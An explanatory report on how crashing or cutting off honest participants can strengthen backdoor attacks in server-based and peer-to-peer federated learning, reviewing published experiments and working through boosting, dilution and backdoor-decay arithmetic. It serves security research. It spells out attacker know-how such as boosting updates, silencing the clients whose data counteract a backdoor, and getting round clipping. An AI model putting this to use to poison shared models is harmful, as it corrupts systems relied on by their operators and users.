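# How disabling honest participants affects backdoor attacks in decentralised learning networks

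## How do decentralised learning networks work, and how are they attacked?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The model is defined by a long list of numbers, called its parameters. In each round, each participant, such as a phone or car, trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting change to the parameters, called its *update*. Combining many updates produces a model that has learned from all the participants' data.

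The arrangement relies on participants whom nobody can vouch for. Some may send updates that plant a *backdoor*, or hidden behaviour, in the model. An attacker may also crash honest participants or cut their connections, leaving fewer honest updates to counteract the backdoor. There is little direct evidence on combining these attacks, and most of it comes from two studies. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, dropped the traffic of chosen clients in networks with a central server. Yar, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, crashed nodes in networks without one. Yar, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea worked on both studies, so the results do not come from independent groups.

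### One round of training

The word "decentralised" can describe either the data or the network. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which introduced federated averaging, uses it because the data stay on people's devices, although a central server runs the training. More recent authors often reserve "decentralised federated learning" for networks with no server. *Server-based* and *peer-to-peer* federated learning are plainer names for the two arrangements.

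In server-based training, the server picks *m* of its *n* clients at random and sends them the current model, $f_{t-1}$. Each chosen client *i* trains that model on its own data for a few passes and sends back its update, $u_i$. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

$$f_t = f_{t-1} + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves. The 2016 paper weighted each client in proportion to the amount of data it holds, while Severi and colleagues and Yar and colleagues give the unweighted form above. Both forms produce one shared model, and the next round starts from it.

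Without a server, each node does its own averaging. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, wrote the basic rule with a table of weights in which the entry $W_{ij}$ is how much node *j* affects node *i*, and a zero means that the two are not connected. Their nodes work in step. Each computes its training step, waits at a barrier, exchanges models with its neighbours and averages. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on peer-to-peer networks, use a version that is easier to read. Node *i* first trains its own model, which gives $\tilde w_i$, and then mixes it with the trained models of its neighbours, the set $N_i$. If the node takes a plain average of those neighbours, the rule is

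$$w_i^{t+1} = \alpha\,\tilde w_i^{\,t} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\tilde w_j^{\,t}$$

with α, between 0 and 1, as the weight that the node gives to itself. In the benchmark's default set-up 20 nodes have 10 neighbours each and α is 0.5. Each neighbour therefore supplies 5 per cent of a node's new model. The nine nodes that are not neighbours supply nothing in that round, and their influence arrives later, if at all, by way of the nodes in between.

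Yar and colleagues have the nodes exchange updates rather than whole models. Each node computes its own update, averages it with those it receives, and applies the result to its own model from the previous round. Each node therefore has its own model, and nodes with different neighbours can end up with quite different ones.

Yar and colleagues use two graphs to describe a decentralised learning network. The *learning graph* links nodes that exchange updates for training, and the *communication graph* links nodes that can pass network packets to each other. Their system runs over GossipSub, a publish-and-subscribe protocol. Node A publishes its update on a channel to which node B subscribes, and the update travels through the mesh rather than over a direct connection from A to B. An update can therefore be lost even when the sender and receiver are both working, and the machine that loses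 it may have no neighbours in the learning graph. Updates sent to a server can be lost in a similar way, since a client's traffic may cross a wireless link, several routers or a chain of other hosts.

### How a participant plants a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a chosen sign, the *trigger*. Under the usual definition, given in the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the model performs well on its main task and misbehaves only under specific conditions. The trigger can be a small pattern of altered pixels or something in the scene itself. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) got an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, without altering the images at test time. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes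 backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training and the test data, which is true of pixel triggers but not of the striped cars. Yar and colleagues use an added pattern in their peer-to-peer experiments.

To plant a backdoor, the malicious participant adds the trigger to part of its own training data and gives those samples the label it wants the model to produce. It trains on the mix of clean and altered samples, then multiplies the resulting update by a *boosting factor* before sending it. In the experiments, half of a malicious node's samples carried the trigger, the target label was class 2, training ran for five local epochs (passes over the data) and the boosting factor was 10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that including both clean and backdoored inputs in each training batch helps the model learn the difference between them.

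An attacker boosts its update to offset the averaging. Suppose ten participants send updates, η is 1, and the attacker's update alone would move the model a distance of 1 towards the backdoor. Suppose also that the nine honest updates together add nothing in that direction. After averaging, the model moves only 0.1 towards the backdoor. If the attacker multiplies its update by 10, the model moves the full distance of 1.

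Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked this out in general. Say the attacker wants the next shared model to be *X*. Near the end of training the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so their sum is close to zero. With the server's rule as written above, the attacker then has to send

$$u_{\text{attacker}} \approx \frac{m}{\eta}\,(X - f_{t-1})$$

because the server will divide this by *m*, multiply it by η and be left with *X*. (Their own version of the rule divides by the total number of participants, *n*, so their factor is *n*/η.) With 100 participants and η at 1 they boosted by 100. One malicious update in one round took the model to almost 100 per cent on the backdoor task and did not affect accuracy on the main task. Ordinary data poisoning, without the boost, failed to introduce the backdoor in one round.

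That demonstration took place under favourable conditions, since the attack works best when the model has nearly converged. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates this one-off replacement as potentially very effective but less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds, as the malicious nodes of Yar and colleagues do. Over many rounds, though, the honest participants' training gradually and unknowingly overwrites what the attacker put in. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that this is why some of their backdoors did not last as well as others. A backdoor on green cars did worse than one on cars in front of a striped wall, perhaps because green cars are closer to what the honest participants already had in their data.

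Yar and colleagues note that a larger boosting factor, like a larger share of poisoned data, makes the attack more successful but also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which somebody may notice.

Researchers therefore use two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success* is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Suppose an attacker wants a model that reads handwritten digits to read any image with a small white square in the corner as a 2. The model is tested on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 others with the square. If it reads 950 of the ordinary images correctly and classifies 900 of the others as a 2, clean accuracy is 95 per cent and attack success is 90 per cent. Both can be high because none of the ordinary images has the square, so the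 backdoor does not affect how the model classifies them. An operator who checks only clean accuracy would therefore see no sign of the attack.

A model with no backdoor can still score above zero on attack success. If a tenth of the images with a square really are 2s, it will score about 10 per cent. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a pixel-pattern attack without boosting failed completely, but the score stayed at 10 per cent because a tenth of the images really were birds.

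In a peer-to-peer network, every node has its own model and its own attack success score. Yar and colleagues average the scores over the nodes, while Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest score among the honest nodes. If three honest nodes have scores of 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the average is 40 per cent and the maximum is 90 per cent, so figures from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

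### Missing updates and bad updates

"Availability attack" has two meanings in this literature. In ordinary computer security, it is an attack that makes a service or machine unreachable. In machine-learning papers, it is usually a kind of poisoning, in which the attacker sends bad updates or trains on bad data until the model is too inaccurate overall to be useful. NIST lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the ways to cause an "availability breakdown", and leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. Severi et al. and Yar et al. also use the phrase for a general loss of accuracy, although the dropping and crashing they study are availability attacks in the computer-security sense.

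In this report, an *availability attack* is any act that stops honest participants' updates from arriving, whether by crashing the participants or by cutting their communication. *Availability poisoning* is sending bad updates to lower overall accuracy. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants clean accuracy to stay high, so they have no use for availability poisoning, but they may benefit considerably from an availability attack.

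A participant can fall silent in more than one way. One that has *crashed* computes nothing and sends nothing. With a *dropped message*, the sender has trained and sent its update, but the update does not reach a particular receiver. One neighbour in a peer-to-peer network may get it while another does not, and a client whose uploads are lost may still be able to download each new model from the server. A *Byzantine* participant, a term from fault-tolerant computing, may send anything, including a boosted update or random numbers, or it may send nothing and appear to have crashed. The participants that the attacker controls are Byzantine, but the honest participants that it silences are not, because any updates they do send are sound.

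A receiver may be unable to tell a crash from a dropped message, because in both cases an expected update does not arrive. It then needs a rule for continuing without that update, and the basic algorithms offer little guidance. The 2016 paper on federated averaging treated clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates as practical problems outside its scope. The rule of Lian and colleagues makes nodes wait for each other at a barrier, so, taken literally, a single dead neighbour could block the others permanently. Severi and colleagues have the server average whatever updates it receives. In the system of Yar and colleagues, nodes keep training when neighbours fail, but the system does not try to replace those neighbours.

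### The combined attacker

A *combined attack* is an availability attack on honest participants together with malicious updates from participants that the attacker controls. The attacker chooses the controlled participants' training data, their training procedure and the updates they send, which need only have the same dimensions as everyone else's. It can also silence some honest participants or block some of the links between them. It cannot change what honest participants compute, alter their updates in transit, or change the rule that the server or the honest nodes use to combine updates.

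Severi and colleagues discuss several ways to silence clients, each with its own limit on the number of victims. Jamming a wireless link is hard to defend against, but the attacker has to be near the client, so scattered clients are hard to reach. Compromising a router is harder, but one router may carry the traffic of many clients. If messages pass through an overlay of ordinary hosts, those hosts are somewhat easier targets than routers.

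The attacker's knowledge depends on the network. In the peer-to-peer study, the attacker sees only the updates that its own nodes receive from their neighbours, but it knows the whole graph of connections and can use it to choose which nodes to take over. Yar and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker may seem powerful, but argue that the graph can be obtained in an open network. In the server-based study, the attacker knows the shared model at every round, since anyone can join as a client and receive it. Severi and colleagues consider three levels of further access. The attacker may read every update because nothing is encrypted, see which clients took part but not what they sent, or see participation only for a fixed subset of clients. Severi and colleagues regard encrypted traffic as the realistic case and include unencrypted traffic as a worst case for comparison.

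The attacks also differ in how the attacker chooses whom to silence. Yar and colleagues write that failures happen "randomly under the attacker's control", which seems to mean that the attacker decides how many neighbours fail but does not choose them for their importance. In Severi and colleagues' attack, the attacker silences the clients that contribute most to the model's accuracy on one class, which is called *targeted dropping*. The malicious clients then try to ruin accuracy on that class, without using a trigger. This is a combined attack but not a backdoor, so it bears on backdoors only by analogy.

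More recent work does not necessarily combine backdoor attacks with disabling honest participants. In Bouchiha and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker controls 15 per cent of the participants by default, has no prior knowledge of the graph and cannot change it. Honest clients may disconnect temporarily, but only because the network is unstable.

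## Why can silencing honest participants strengthen a backdoor?

Averaging dilutes a malicious update with honest ones, so each missing honest update weakens the dilution. For example, a node might have 12 neighbours, one of which is malicious and uses a boosting factor of 10. These numbers match the default set-up of Yar and colleagues, where nodes have 12 neighbours on average and three of the 60 nodes are malicious. That gives about 0.6 malicious neighbours per honest node, so having one is fairly ordinary.

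The node averages 13 updates, its own and its neighbours'. If all of them have the same length before boosting, the boosted malicious update counts as 10, while those from the 11 honest neighbours and the node itself count as 12 in total. If six honest neighbours then crash, the honest total falls to 6. The ratio of malicious to honest weight rises from 10:12 to 10:6, so the attacker's relative weight doubles without any change to its own update.

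Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, give a condition for when the malicious side wins. They treat the clients as two groups and consider the simple case in which the groups pull in exactly opposite directions. If a fraction α of the clients is malicious, and their updates are β times as long as the honest ones, the combined step goes the attacker's way when

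$$\alpha\beta > 1-\alpha$$

Their β is a ratio of learning rates, but for a single training step it has the same effect as boosting. In the example, α starts at 1/13, and the attacker's boosted weight of 10/13 is less than the honest participants' 12/13. After six crashes, α is 1/7, and the attacker's 10/7 exceeds the honest 6/7. Three crashes would have been enough to reverse the balance. Real updates conflict in only some of their dimensions, so we shouldn't expect a model to flip at the third crash, but the comparison shows that each crash favours the attacker.

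An attacker could get the same balance without crashing anyone by boosting its update by a factor of 20. But a larger boost lowers clean accuracy, and the receiver may clip long updates. Suppose clipping brings the malicious update back to ordinary length. The balance is then 1 to 12, and crashing six honest participants makes it 1 to 6, so crashes still double the attacker's relative weight when boosting no longer works.

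The same calculation applies when a server averages the updates. Severi and colleagues use ten clients per round, a server learning rate of 0.25 and a boosting factor of 10. If the honest updates roughly cancel, one malicious client moves the shared model a quarter of the way to the attacker's target model (10 × 0.25 / 10). If three honest updates fail to arrive and the server averages the other seven, the model moves 36 per cent of the way (10 × 0.25 / 7).

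### What the receiver does about missing updates

The effect of silencing honest participants depends largely on the rule for handling missing updates. The figures below are calculated rather than measured. Each weight is the number of updates of that kind, after boosting, divided by the number of updates in the average.

| Rule, after six honest crashes | Malicious weight | Weight of new honest updates | Weight of old honest updates |
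|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes, for comparison | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Average the rest | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Count as zero | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Reuse the last update | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When six of the 12 honest participants are silenced, a node that averages the remaining updates divides by 7 instead of 13. The malicious update's weight almost doubles, from 1/13 to 1/7, while the combined honest weight falls only slightly, from 12/13 to 6/7.

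A node that counts missing updates as zero still divides by 13, so the malicious push is unchanged and the honest weight halves. The balance is again 10 to 6, so the model moves in the same direction as it would if the node averaged only the updates it received, but only 7/13 as far. The attacker gains nothing from this in the first round. It gains later, when there is a backdoor to correct and only half the usual correction. Counting missing contributions as zero makes sense only when nodes exchange updates. If they exchange whole models, averaging in a model made of zeros would shrink every parameter. The nearest equivalent is for the node to replace each missing model with its own model from the previous round.

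Reusing the silenced neighbours' last updates keeps the nominal balance at 10 to 12, but the neighbours computed those updates from an earlier version of the model. If the attacker silenced them before starting to plant the backdoor, repeating their updates every round does not correct for it.

If the node waits, it takes no step, so no update has any effect, including the malicious one. The attacker has stopped the node's training but has not planted a backdoor. If the silenced neighbours are only late, waiting restores the original 10 to 12. A real system would probably set a time limit, and would then need one of the other rules for when the limit runs out.

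### Random failures and chosen ones

All of this assumes that only honest neighbours crash. If six of the 12 neighbours fail at random, the malicious one survives half the time. It then supplies one of the six remaining neighbours' updates, so its expected share is half of 1/6, or 1/12, the same as before the failures. The node always includes its own update in the full average, so the expected malicious weight there drops slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71.

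Lachnit and Karame's model leads to the same conclusion more generally. In the model, the attacker's success depends on the fraction of clients that are malicious, not directly on the total number of clients. Removing the same proportion of honest and malicious clients therefore does not change the attacker's success.

The average hides variation between nodes. Suppose the failures are permanent and there are many nodes like this one. Half of them lose their malicious neighbour, and the other half have a balance of 10 to 6 for the rest of training. The mean attack success across all the nodes might then barely change while the highest score rises considerably.

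Random failures can raise the mean only if another factor is involved. The attacker may keep its own nodes running. This is the weakest kind of targeting, since it requires no knowledge of which honest nodes matter, but it is enough to produce the 10 to 6 balance. Yar and colleagues do not specify whether malicious nodes could be among those that failed. Alternatively, a thinner network may train faster, which would make a backdoor measured after a fixed number of rounds look stronger because the whole model is further along in training. This could apply to their results, since clean accuracy rose slightly as more neighbours failed.

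### How honest training wears a backdoor away

A single round understates the effect, because honest updates also undo what the attacker achieved in earlier rounds. Let *s*(*t*) be the strength of the backdoor after round *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1 that stands in roughly for attack success. In each round honest training removes a fraction *h* of the backdoor and the attacker adds an amount *m*:

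$$s(t+1) = (1-h)\,s(t) + m$$

This illustration uses values chosen for easy arithmetic, not fitted to any experiment. With *h* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.04, the backdoor's strength grows from 0 to 0.04, then 0.076, then 0.108. Growth slows because a stronger backdoor loses more each round, and it stops when the loss, *hs*, equals the push, *m*. This happens when the strength reaches *m*/*h*, which is 0.4. Halving *h* to 0.05 raises this plateau to 0.8.

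In the example, counting missing updates as zero halves *h* and leaves *m* unchanged. Averaging the remaining updates lowers *h* only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.093, but raises *m* from 0.04 to 0.074. Both methods double *m*/*h*, so *s* plateaus at 0.8 either way, but it gets there sooner with averaging. Ten rounds after the attack begins, *s* is 0.26 without crashes, 0.32 if the node counts missing updates as zero and 0.50 if it averages the rest.

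Under the reuse rule, the effect depends on when the six neighbours crash. If they crash before the attack, their old updates contain no correction for the backdoor, which again plateaus at 0.8. If they crash once the backdoor has settled at 0.4, their last updates contain the correction needed to hold it there, and the node keeps applying them, so the backdoor stays at 0.4. This assumes that an old correction still works after the model has changed, which becomes less plausible with every round.

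The equation allows *s* to exceed 1, but attack success cannot. If the push is three times as strong, at 0.12, the two plateaus are 1.2 and 2.4, and both mean a complete backdoor. Crashes then only make the backdoor complete sooner, after about 11 rounds with *h* at 0.05 instead of about 17 with *h* at 0.1. At round 11, attack success is 1 with *h* at 0.05 and 0.82 with *h* at 0.1, but at round 30 there is no difference. In Yar and colleagues' results, the gaps between failure levels also closed once attack success reached 100 per cent.

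Halving *h* probably less than doubles the plateau, even well below the ceiling. An attacker that already succeeds on most triggered inputs has few left to gain, which can be modelled by replacing *m* with *m*(1 − *s*). The plateau is then *m*/(*m* + *h*), and halving *h* from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from 0.29 to 0.44. If *m* is ten times as large, the same change raises it only from 0.80 to 0.89.

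Weak attackers have the most to gain from silencing others. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks using one malicious client, which the server picked about ten times in 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary boosted backdoor reached 67 per cent and the paper's own attack reached 99.9 per cent. Crashing honest clients might help the first attacker considerably, but it could hardly help the second, except to reach that level sooner.

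### What happens after the attacker leaves

Experiments in which the attacker stops taking part isolate the honest correction, because *m* is then zero. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains the backdoor's decay with an example in which the backdoor depends on a single parameter. The attacker has raised that parameter, and each later round gives honest updates another chance to lower it.

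In tests on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent within 11 rounds of the attacker's departure and reached zero after 24. The proposed attack uses the previous round's combined update to find the parameters that changed most, and leaves those alone. Honest training rarely changes the other parameters, so the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds.

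That was an early attempt at durability, and later evidence that honest training removes backdoors is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report that conventional backdoors last 100 to 200 rounds, but their own attack still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker. It trains the model to represent a triggered image much as it represents a real member of the target class, which leaves no separate trigger feature for honest training to erase. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The success rates of Neurotoxin and a standard pixel-pattern backdoor then declined gradually, while the success rate of a newer attack that tunes its trigger during training stayed high.

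*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor decayed quickly at first and then very slowly. One of four clients trained a surveillance model to classify crimes in dark footage as normal scenes. In one set-up with intermittent attacks, attack success after the attack was at or above 50 per cent in 3 rounds, 40 per cent in 16, 30 per cent in 169 and 25 per cent in 382. If the model lost a fixed fraction of the backdoor each round, the fall from 50 to 40 per cent would take slightly longer than the fall from 30 to 25.

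That long tail is hard to interpret because an unattacked model will also miss some crimes in the dark, and without its error rate we can't tell how much of the last 25 per cent is due to the backdoor. The simple equation can also err in the other direction, by predicting too slow a decline. At a constant rate of loss, a backdoor that takes 11 rounds to fall to 50 per cent should still have more than 20 per cent left at round 24, but Zhang and colleagues' ordinary backdoor had nothing left by then. The equation is useful for understanding why a plateau moves, but not for predicting how many rounds a backdoor will last.

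Lachnit and Karame provide better evidence that the strength of honest training matters. They varied the honest clients' learning rate while training an image classifier with 100 clients, 10 per cent of them malicious, for 200 rounds of attack and 4,000 rounds afterwards. Across four recent attacks, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the time that backdoor accuracy stayed above 50 per cent by 87 to 100 per cent. A rate that high can harm the main task, but 0.2 gave clean accuracy comparable to 0.05 and still made the model considerably more resistant. Lachnit and Karame suggest that larger honest updates carry more weight against the malicious ones, and that a higher learning rate also helps the model to generalise, so the added weight does not explain all of the improvement.

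Lachnit and Karame also noticed that some published backdoors had been tested when honest clients' updates were unusually weak. In the original experiments on A3FL, one of the strongest attacks, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79 per cent, though clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 per cent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes an attack that deliberately exploits this weakness by planting the backdoor late in training, when honest updates have little effect.

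None of this proves that a backdoor decays more slowly with fewer honest participants. If the attacker has gone and the receiver averages whatever arrives, an average of five honest updates moves the model about as far as an average of 11. Silencing honest nodes would prolong the backdoor only if the receiver counted their missing updates as zero or if the silenced nodes had something that the others lacked. When Zhang and colleagues ran a test with 100 devices per round instead of 10, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds instead of 17. But the attacker had taken part in 150 rounds in the larger test and 40 in the smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of having more honest devices.

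### When few participants hold the relevant data

Honest updates often differ in how much they weaken a backdoor, which a simple count ignores. In Zhang and colleagues' Reddit experiments, two of the three triggers used phrases made of very common words. Honest devices constantly trained on those words and erased the ordinary backdoor almost immediately. A backdoor on a rarer phrase about roads in particular places lasted longer. The correction therefore seems to come largely from honest participants whose own data overlap with the backdoor.

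If only a few participants have such data, an attacker can remove most of the correction by silencing some of them. Severi and colleagues' experiments have this structure, although they involve no backdoor. In one set-up, 15 of 60 clients hold examples of the relevant class, and the server picks ten clients per round. On average 2.5 of the ten have these examples, and only about 4 per cent of rounds include none of the 15. If the attacker silences ten of the 15, a sixth of the network, the average number of updates from the 15 falls by two thirds to 0.8 per round, and about 39 per cent of rounds include no update from any of the 15.

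Rounds in which no holder takes part may also harm the model. Severi and colleagues hypothesise that, on their harder datasets, the shared model forgets the class during these rounds, which would explain why its error on the class jumps. If so, the remaining holders' updates partly go towards restoring what the model has just forgotten.

Silencing clients at random is far less efficient here, so the attacker first has to find the clients that hold data from the class. In Severi and colleagues' handwriting experiments, 15 of 100 clients hold such data, so an attacker that drops 15 clients at random can expect to hit only two or three of the holders. This fits their finding that random drops left accuracy on the class almost unchanged.

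The same approach could protect a backdoor triggered by a natural feature, such as striped cars, because the clients with photographs of striped cars are the ones whose training contradicts it. This is an inference from the two sets of experiments, neither of which silenced clients to protect a backdoor. If the trigger is an added pixel pattern, it is much less clear which clients the attacker should silence, because no honest client has examples of the trigger.

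## How much did crashed neighbours help a backdoor in peer-to-peer experiments?

Only one experiment appears to have measured a backdoor's success while honest participants' updates were missing. Yar and colleagues ran it on a simulated peer-to-peer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Every node had the same number of examples of each digit, so no honest node had data that the others lacked. The experiment therefore tests the effect of losing honest updates in general, rather than those of particular nodes.

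### The experiment and its results

The 60 nodes formed a Watts–Strogatz graph, which starts as a ring with links between nearby nodes and then has some of those links moved to random places. No two nodes were more than three links apart. Each node received 5,200 images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. All the nodes started from the same model and trained synchronously.

The attack used the settings described earlier, with three malicious nodes and a boosting factor of 10. At each node, 0, 2, 4 or 6 of the roughly 12 neighbours failed, and the node averaged the updates that did arrive. In the first version of the paper, from January 2023, Yar and colleagues reported attack success after fixed numbers of rounds, averaged over three runs:

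| Failed neighbours per node | Attack success at round 70 | Attack success at round 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 69% |
| 2 | 38% | 78% |
| 4 | 41% | 82% |
| 6 | 50% | 94% |

By round 150, the attack success rate was 94 per cent with no failures and 100 per cent with six. By round 200, it was 100 per cent at every failure level.

Yar and colleagues conclude that an attacker can amplify a backdoor by causing failures. The differences are large enough to matter. At round 110, the share of triggered images that escaped the backdoor fell from 31 per cent with no failures to 6 per cent with six. Attack success also rose with every increase in failures at both rounds, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only three runs, the 3- and 4-point differences between two and four failures could easily be noise.

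The larger gains required removing half of the network's traffic. The 60 nodes had 12 neighbours each, so together they would normally receive 720 updates per round. Six failures per node removed 360 of these and raised attack success by 16 points at round 70 and 25 points at round 110. Two failures per node removed a sixth of the traffic and raised attack success by 4 and 9 points at the same rounds.

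### Did the failures strengthen the backdoor or speed up training?

Yar and colleagues also ran the network without an attack, and the same failures raised clean accuracy at round 70 from 92 to 95 per cent. These runs had no malicious update that could gain weight, so losing neighbours seems to have made ordinary training faster. Attack success generally grows as training continues, so faster training alone could raise it at a given round.

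Two conjectures might explain why a node learns faster from fewer neighbours. The first is that every node has its own model, so a neighbour computes its update from a slightly different starting point and the update may not suit the receiver. With fewer neighbours, the node's own update has more weight, making up 1/7 of the average with six neighbours and 1/13 with 12. The second is that updates pointing in different directions partly cancel out, so an average of seven tends to be larger than an average of 13 and moves the model further.

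Faster training could explain the whole gain, without any change in the balance between malicious and honest updates, if six failures made training between 26 and 36 per cent faster. With no failures, attack success rose from 34 per cent at round 70 to 69 per cent at round 110, passing 50 per cent at about round 88 if the rise was linear. With six failures, it was already 50 per cent at round 70, a lead of 18 rounds. At round 110 it was 94 per cent, a lead of 40 rounds, because the network without failures did not reach that level until round 150.

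The clean accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the actual speed-up. Suppose the model's error rate without failures falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The error rate of 8 per cent at round 70 would then fall to 5 per cent at round 112 and 2.8 per cent at round 200. The last figure roughly fits the 97 per cent accuracy the network eventually reached in the later experiments. With six failures, the error rate was 5 per cent at round 70. On this estimate, training was 60 per cent faster, which is more than enough to explain the rise in attack success.

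However, the estimate relies on runs without an attack, and the speed-up may be smaller under attack. If only honest updates go missing, the boosted updates gain weight, which tends to lower clean accuracy. Attack success is also not a simple measure of training progress. In separate runs with 30 nodes, Yar and colleagues found an early peak in attack success while clean accuracy was still very low. They attribute the peak to boosted updates that the honest majority had not yet offset. It was smaller when they reduced the boosting factor or the number of malicious nodes.

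The cause may not matter much to an operator who always trains for 110 rounds. With six failures per node, the trigger works on 94 per cent of images instead of 69 per cent, whether the attacker gained influence or training moved faster. The cause matters more to an operator who stops once the model is accurate enough. If faster training explains the whole effect, the network with failures reaches that accuracy sooner, and the backdoor is no stronger at that point than it would have been without failures.

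### Comparing models at the same accuracy

By June 2023, Yar and colleagues had revised the paper to compare attacks at the same level of accuracy, because in practice training may stop once a model reaches a certain accuracy. Missing updates generally helped the attacker when clean accuracy was 80 or 90 per cent, but not when it was 95 or 97 per cent.

The gains at 80 and 90 per cent accuracy are better evidence of amplification than those at fixed rounds. If failures speed up training, a network with failures reaches 90 per cent accuracy in fewer rounds, so the malicious nodes have less time to plant the backdoor. Higher attack success at that point can't be due simply to extra training.

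However, the gains may not come directly from the attacker's greater weight. A heavier malicious update may slow down ordinary learning, so the network needs more rounds to reach 90 per cent and the attacker has more time. The crashes would still help the attacker, but indirectly. The early peak could also affect the comparison, particularly at 80 per cent. If attack success is still falling from its peak, a network that reaches 80 per cent in fewer rounds may be at an earlier point in that fall.

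Crashes gave no gain once the model had reached 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, but this doesn't show that they never help against a well-trained model. At 97 per cent, the attack was highly successful wherever the attacker placed its nodes, so this attacker didn't need crashes and they could add very little. A weaker attacker might still have benefited from them at that stage.

The January figures look less favourable to the attacker when compared in the same way. At round 70, the network with six failures had 95 per cent clean accuracy in the run without an attack and 50 per cent attack success in the run with one. On the rough estimate above, the network without failures reached 95 per cent accuracy at about round 112, when its attack success was about 70 per cent. At equal accuracy, the failures would therefore have reduced attack success by about 20 points. This is weak evidence that crashes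 hurt the attacker, because the calculation combines runs with and without an attack and relies on an assumed learning curve. But it does mean that the January figures alone can't establish that crashes helped.

The two sets of results may also involve attackers in different positions in the network. The 34 per cent score at round 70 matches the result for malicious nodes placed at random, not for those chosen by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. The match suggests that the January failure experiment used random positions. In the June version, Yar and colleagues use PageRank unless they specify otherwise, and they specify nothing else for the failure experiment. They also found that central positions were generally about twice as effective as random ones at clean accuracies of 90 and 93 per cent. If the placement did change, the matched-accuracy results come from different runs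 from the January ones, and the June attacker had less room to gain from failures.

### Which updates went missing?

What the results mean also depends on whether malicious nodes could fail. In the June 2023 version of Yar and colleagues' paper, the attacker controls the random failures and would presumably spare its own nodes. In a later revision, nodes simply fail at random. Neither version specifies whether the three malicious nodes were exempt.

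If malicious nodes were exempt from crashing, the failures raised their share of the remaining nodes. Otherwise, their expected share stayed about the same, and the January gains would need another explanation, such as faster training.

It is also unclear whether any nodes crashed in the ordinary sense. Yar and colleagues write about node failures, but they count failed links per node and describe the effect as missed updates. If half of a typical node's neighbours had crashed, about half the network would have been down. Random crashes would have affected nodes unevenly, with some losing four neighbours and others eight. A fixed number of failures at every node fits better with a simulation in which all 60 nodes kept running and each receiver missed some updates. In that case, an update that failed to reach one neighbour could still have reached others.

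A real crash would differ because it would remove the node's data from training and stop its model from improving. The average scores would depend on whether Yar and colleagues included crashed nodes. Their formula for attack success averages over all participants, apparently including the malicious ones. Including three malicious nodes out of 60 could add at most 5 points to the average, so it can't account for the gains in the table.

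How long the failures last also matters. If malicious nodes can fail, a node that loses the same six neighbours for all of training could avoid malicious updates throughout, whereas losing a different six each round would only interrupt them.

Failures can also work against the attacker by cutting the routes along which a backdoor spreads. Three malicious nodes with 12 neighbours each can send updates directly to at most 36 of the 57 honest nodes. Yet average attack success reached 100 per cent, so the backdoor must also have spread through honest nodes. This is possible if an honest node's update includes changes it took from its neighbours. The later revision defines an update as the difference between a node's models in consecutive rounds, which could include such changes. If honest nodes do pass the backdoor on, missing updates give the attacker more influence over some nodes but fewer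 ways to reach the rest, and any gain is the net result of these two effects.

### What would a clean test have to vary?

No independent group appears to have repeated the failure experiment. The closest work is *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, which studies a different peer-to-peer algorithm. It found that resilience to poisoning depends on several factors, including churn (nodes leaving and joining during training). This supports the general idea that participation matters, but does not replicate the backdoor result.

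Nita-Rotaru (2023), a co-author, listed the paper in her slides as part of IEEE CNS 2023, a conference on communications and network security, but there seems to be no other confirmation that it appeared there. In the June 2023 version, Yar and colleagues promise to release all their code. The code for the failure experiment could show which nodes failed, for how long, and whether the attacker's own nodes were exempt.

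A new experiment would need to separate the loss of neighbours from the change in balance between malicious and honest updates. One way is to adjust the boosting factor. In the earlier example of a node with one malicious neighbour out of 12, silencing six honest neighbours changed the balance from 10:12 to 10:6. Four runs can vary the two factors separately:

| Balance of malicious to honest weight | All 12 neighbours active | Six honest neighbours silent |
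|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Boosting factor 10 | Boosting factor 5 |
| 10:6 | Boosting factor 20 | Boosting factor 10 |

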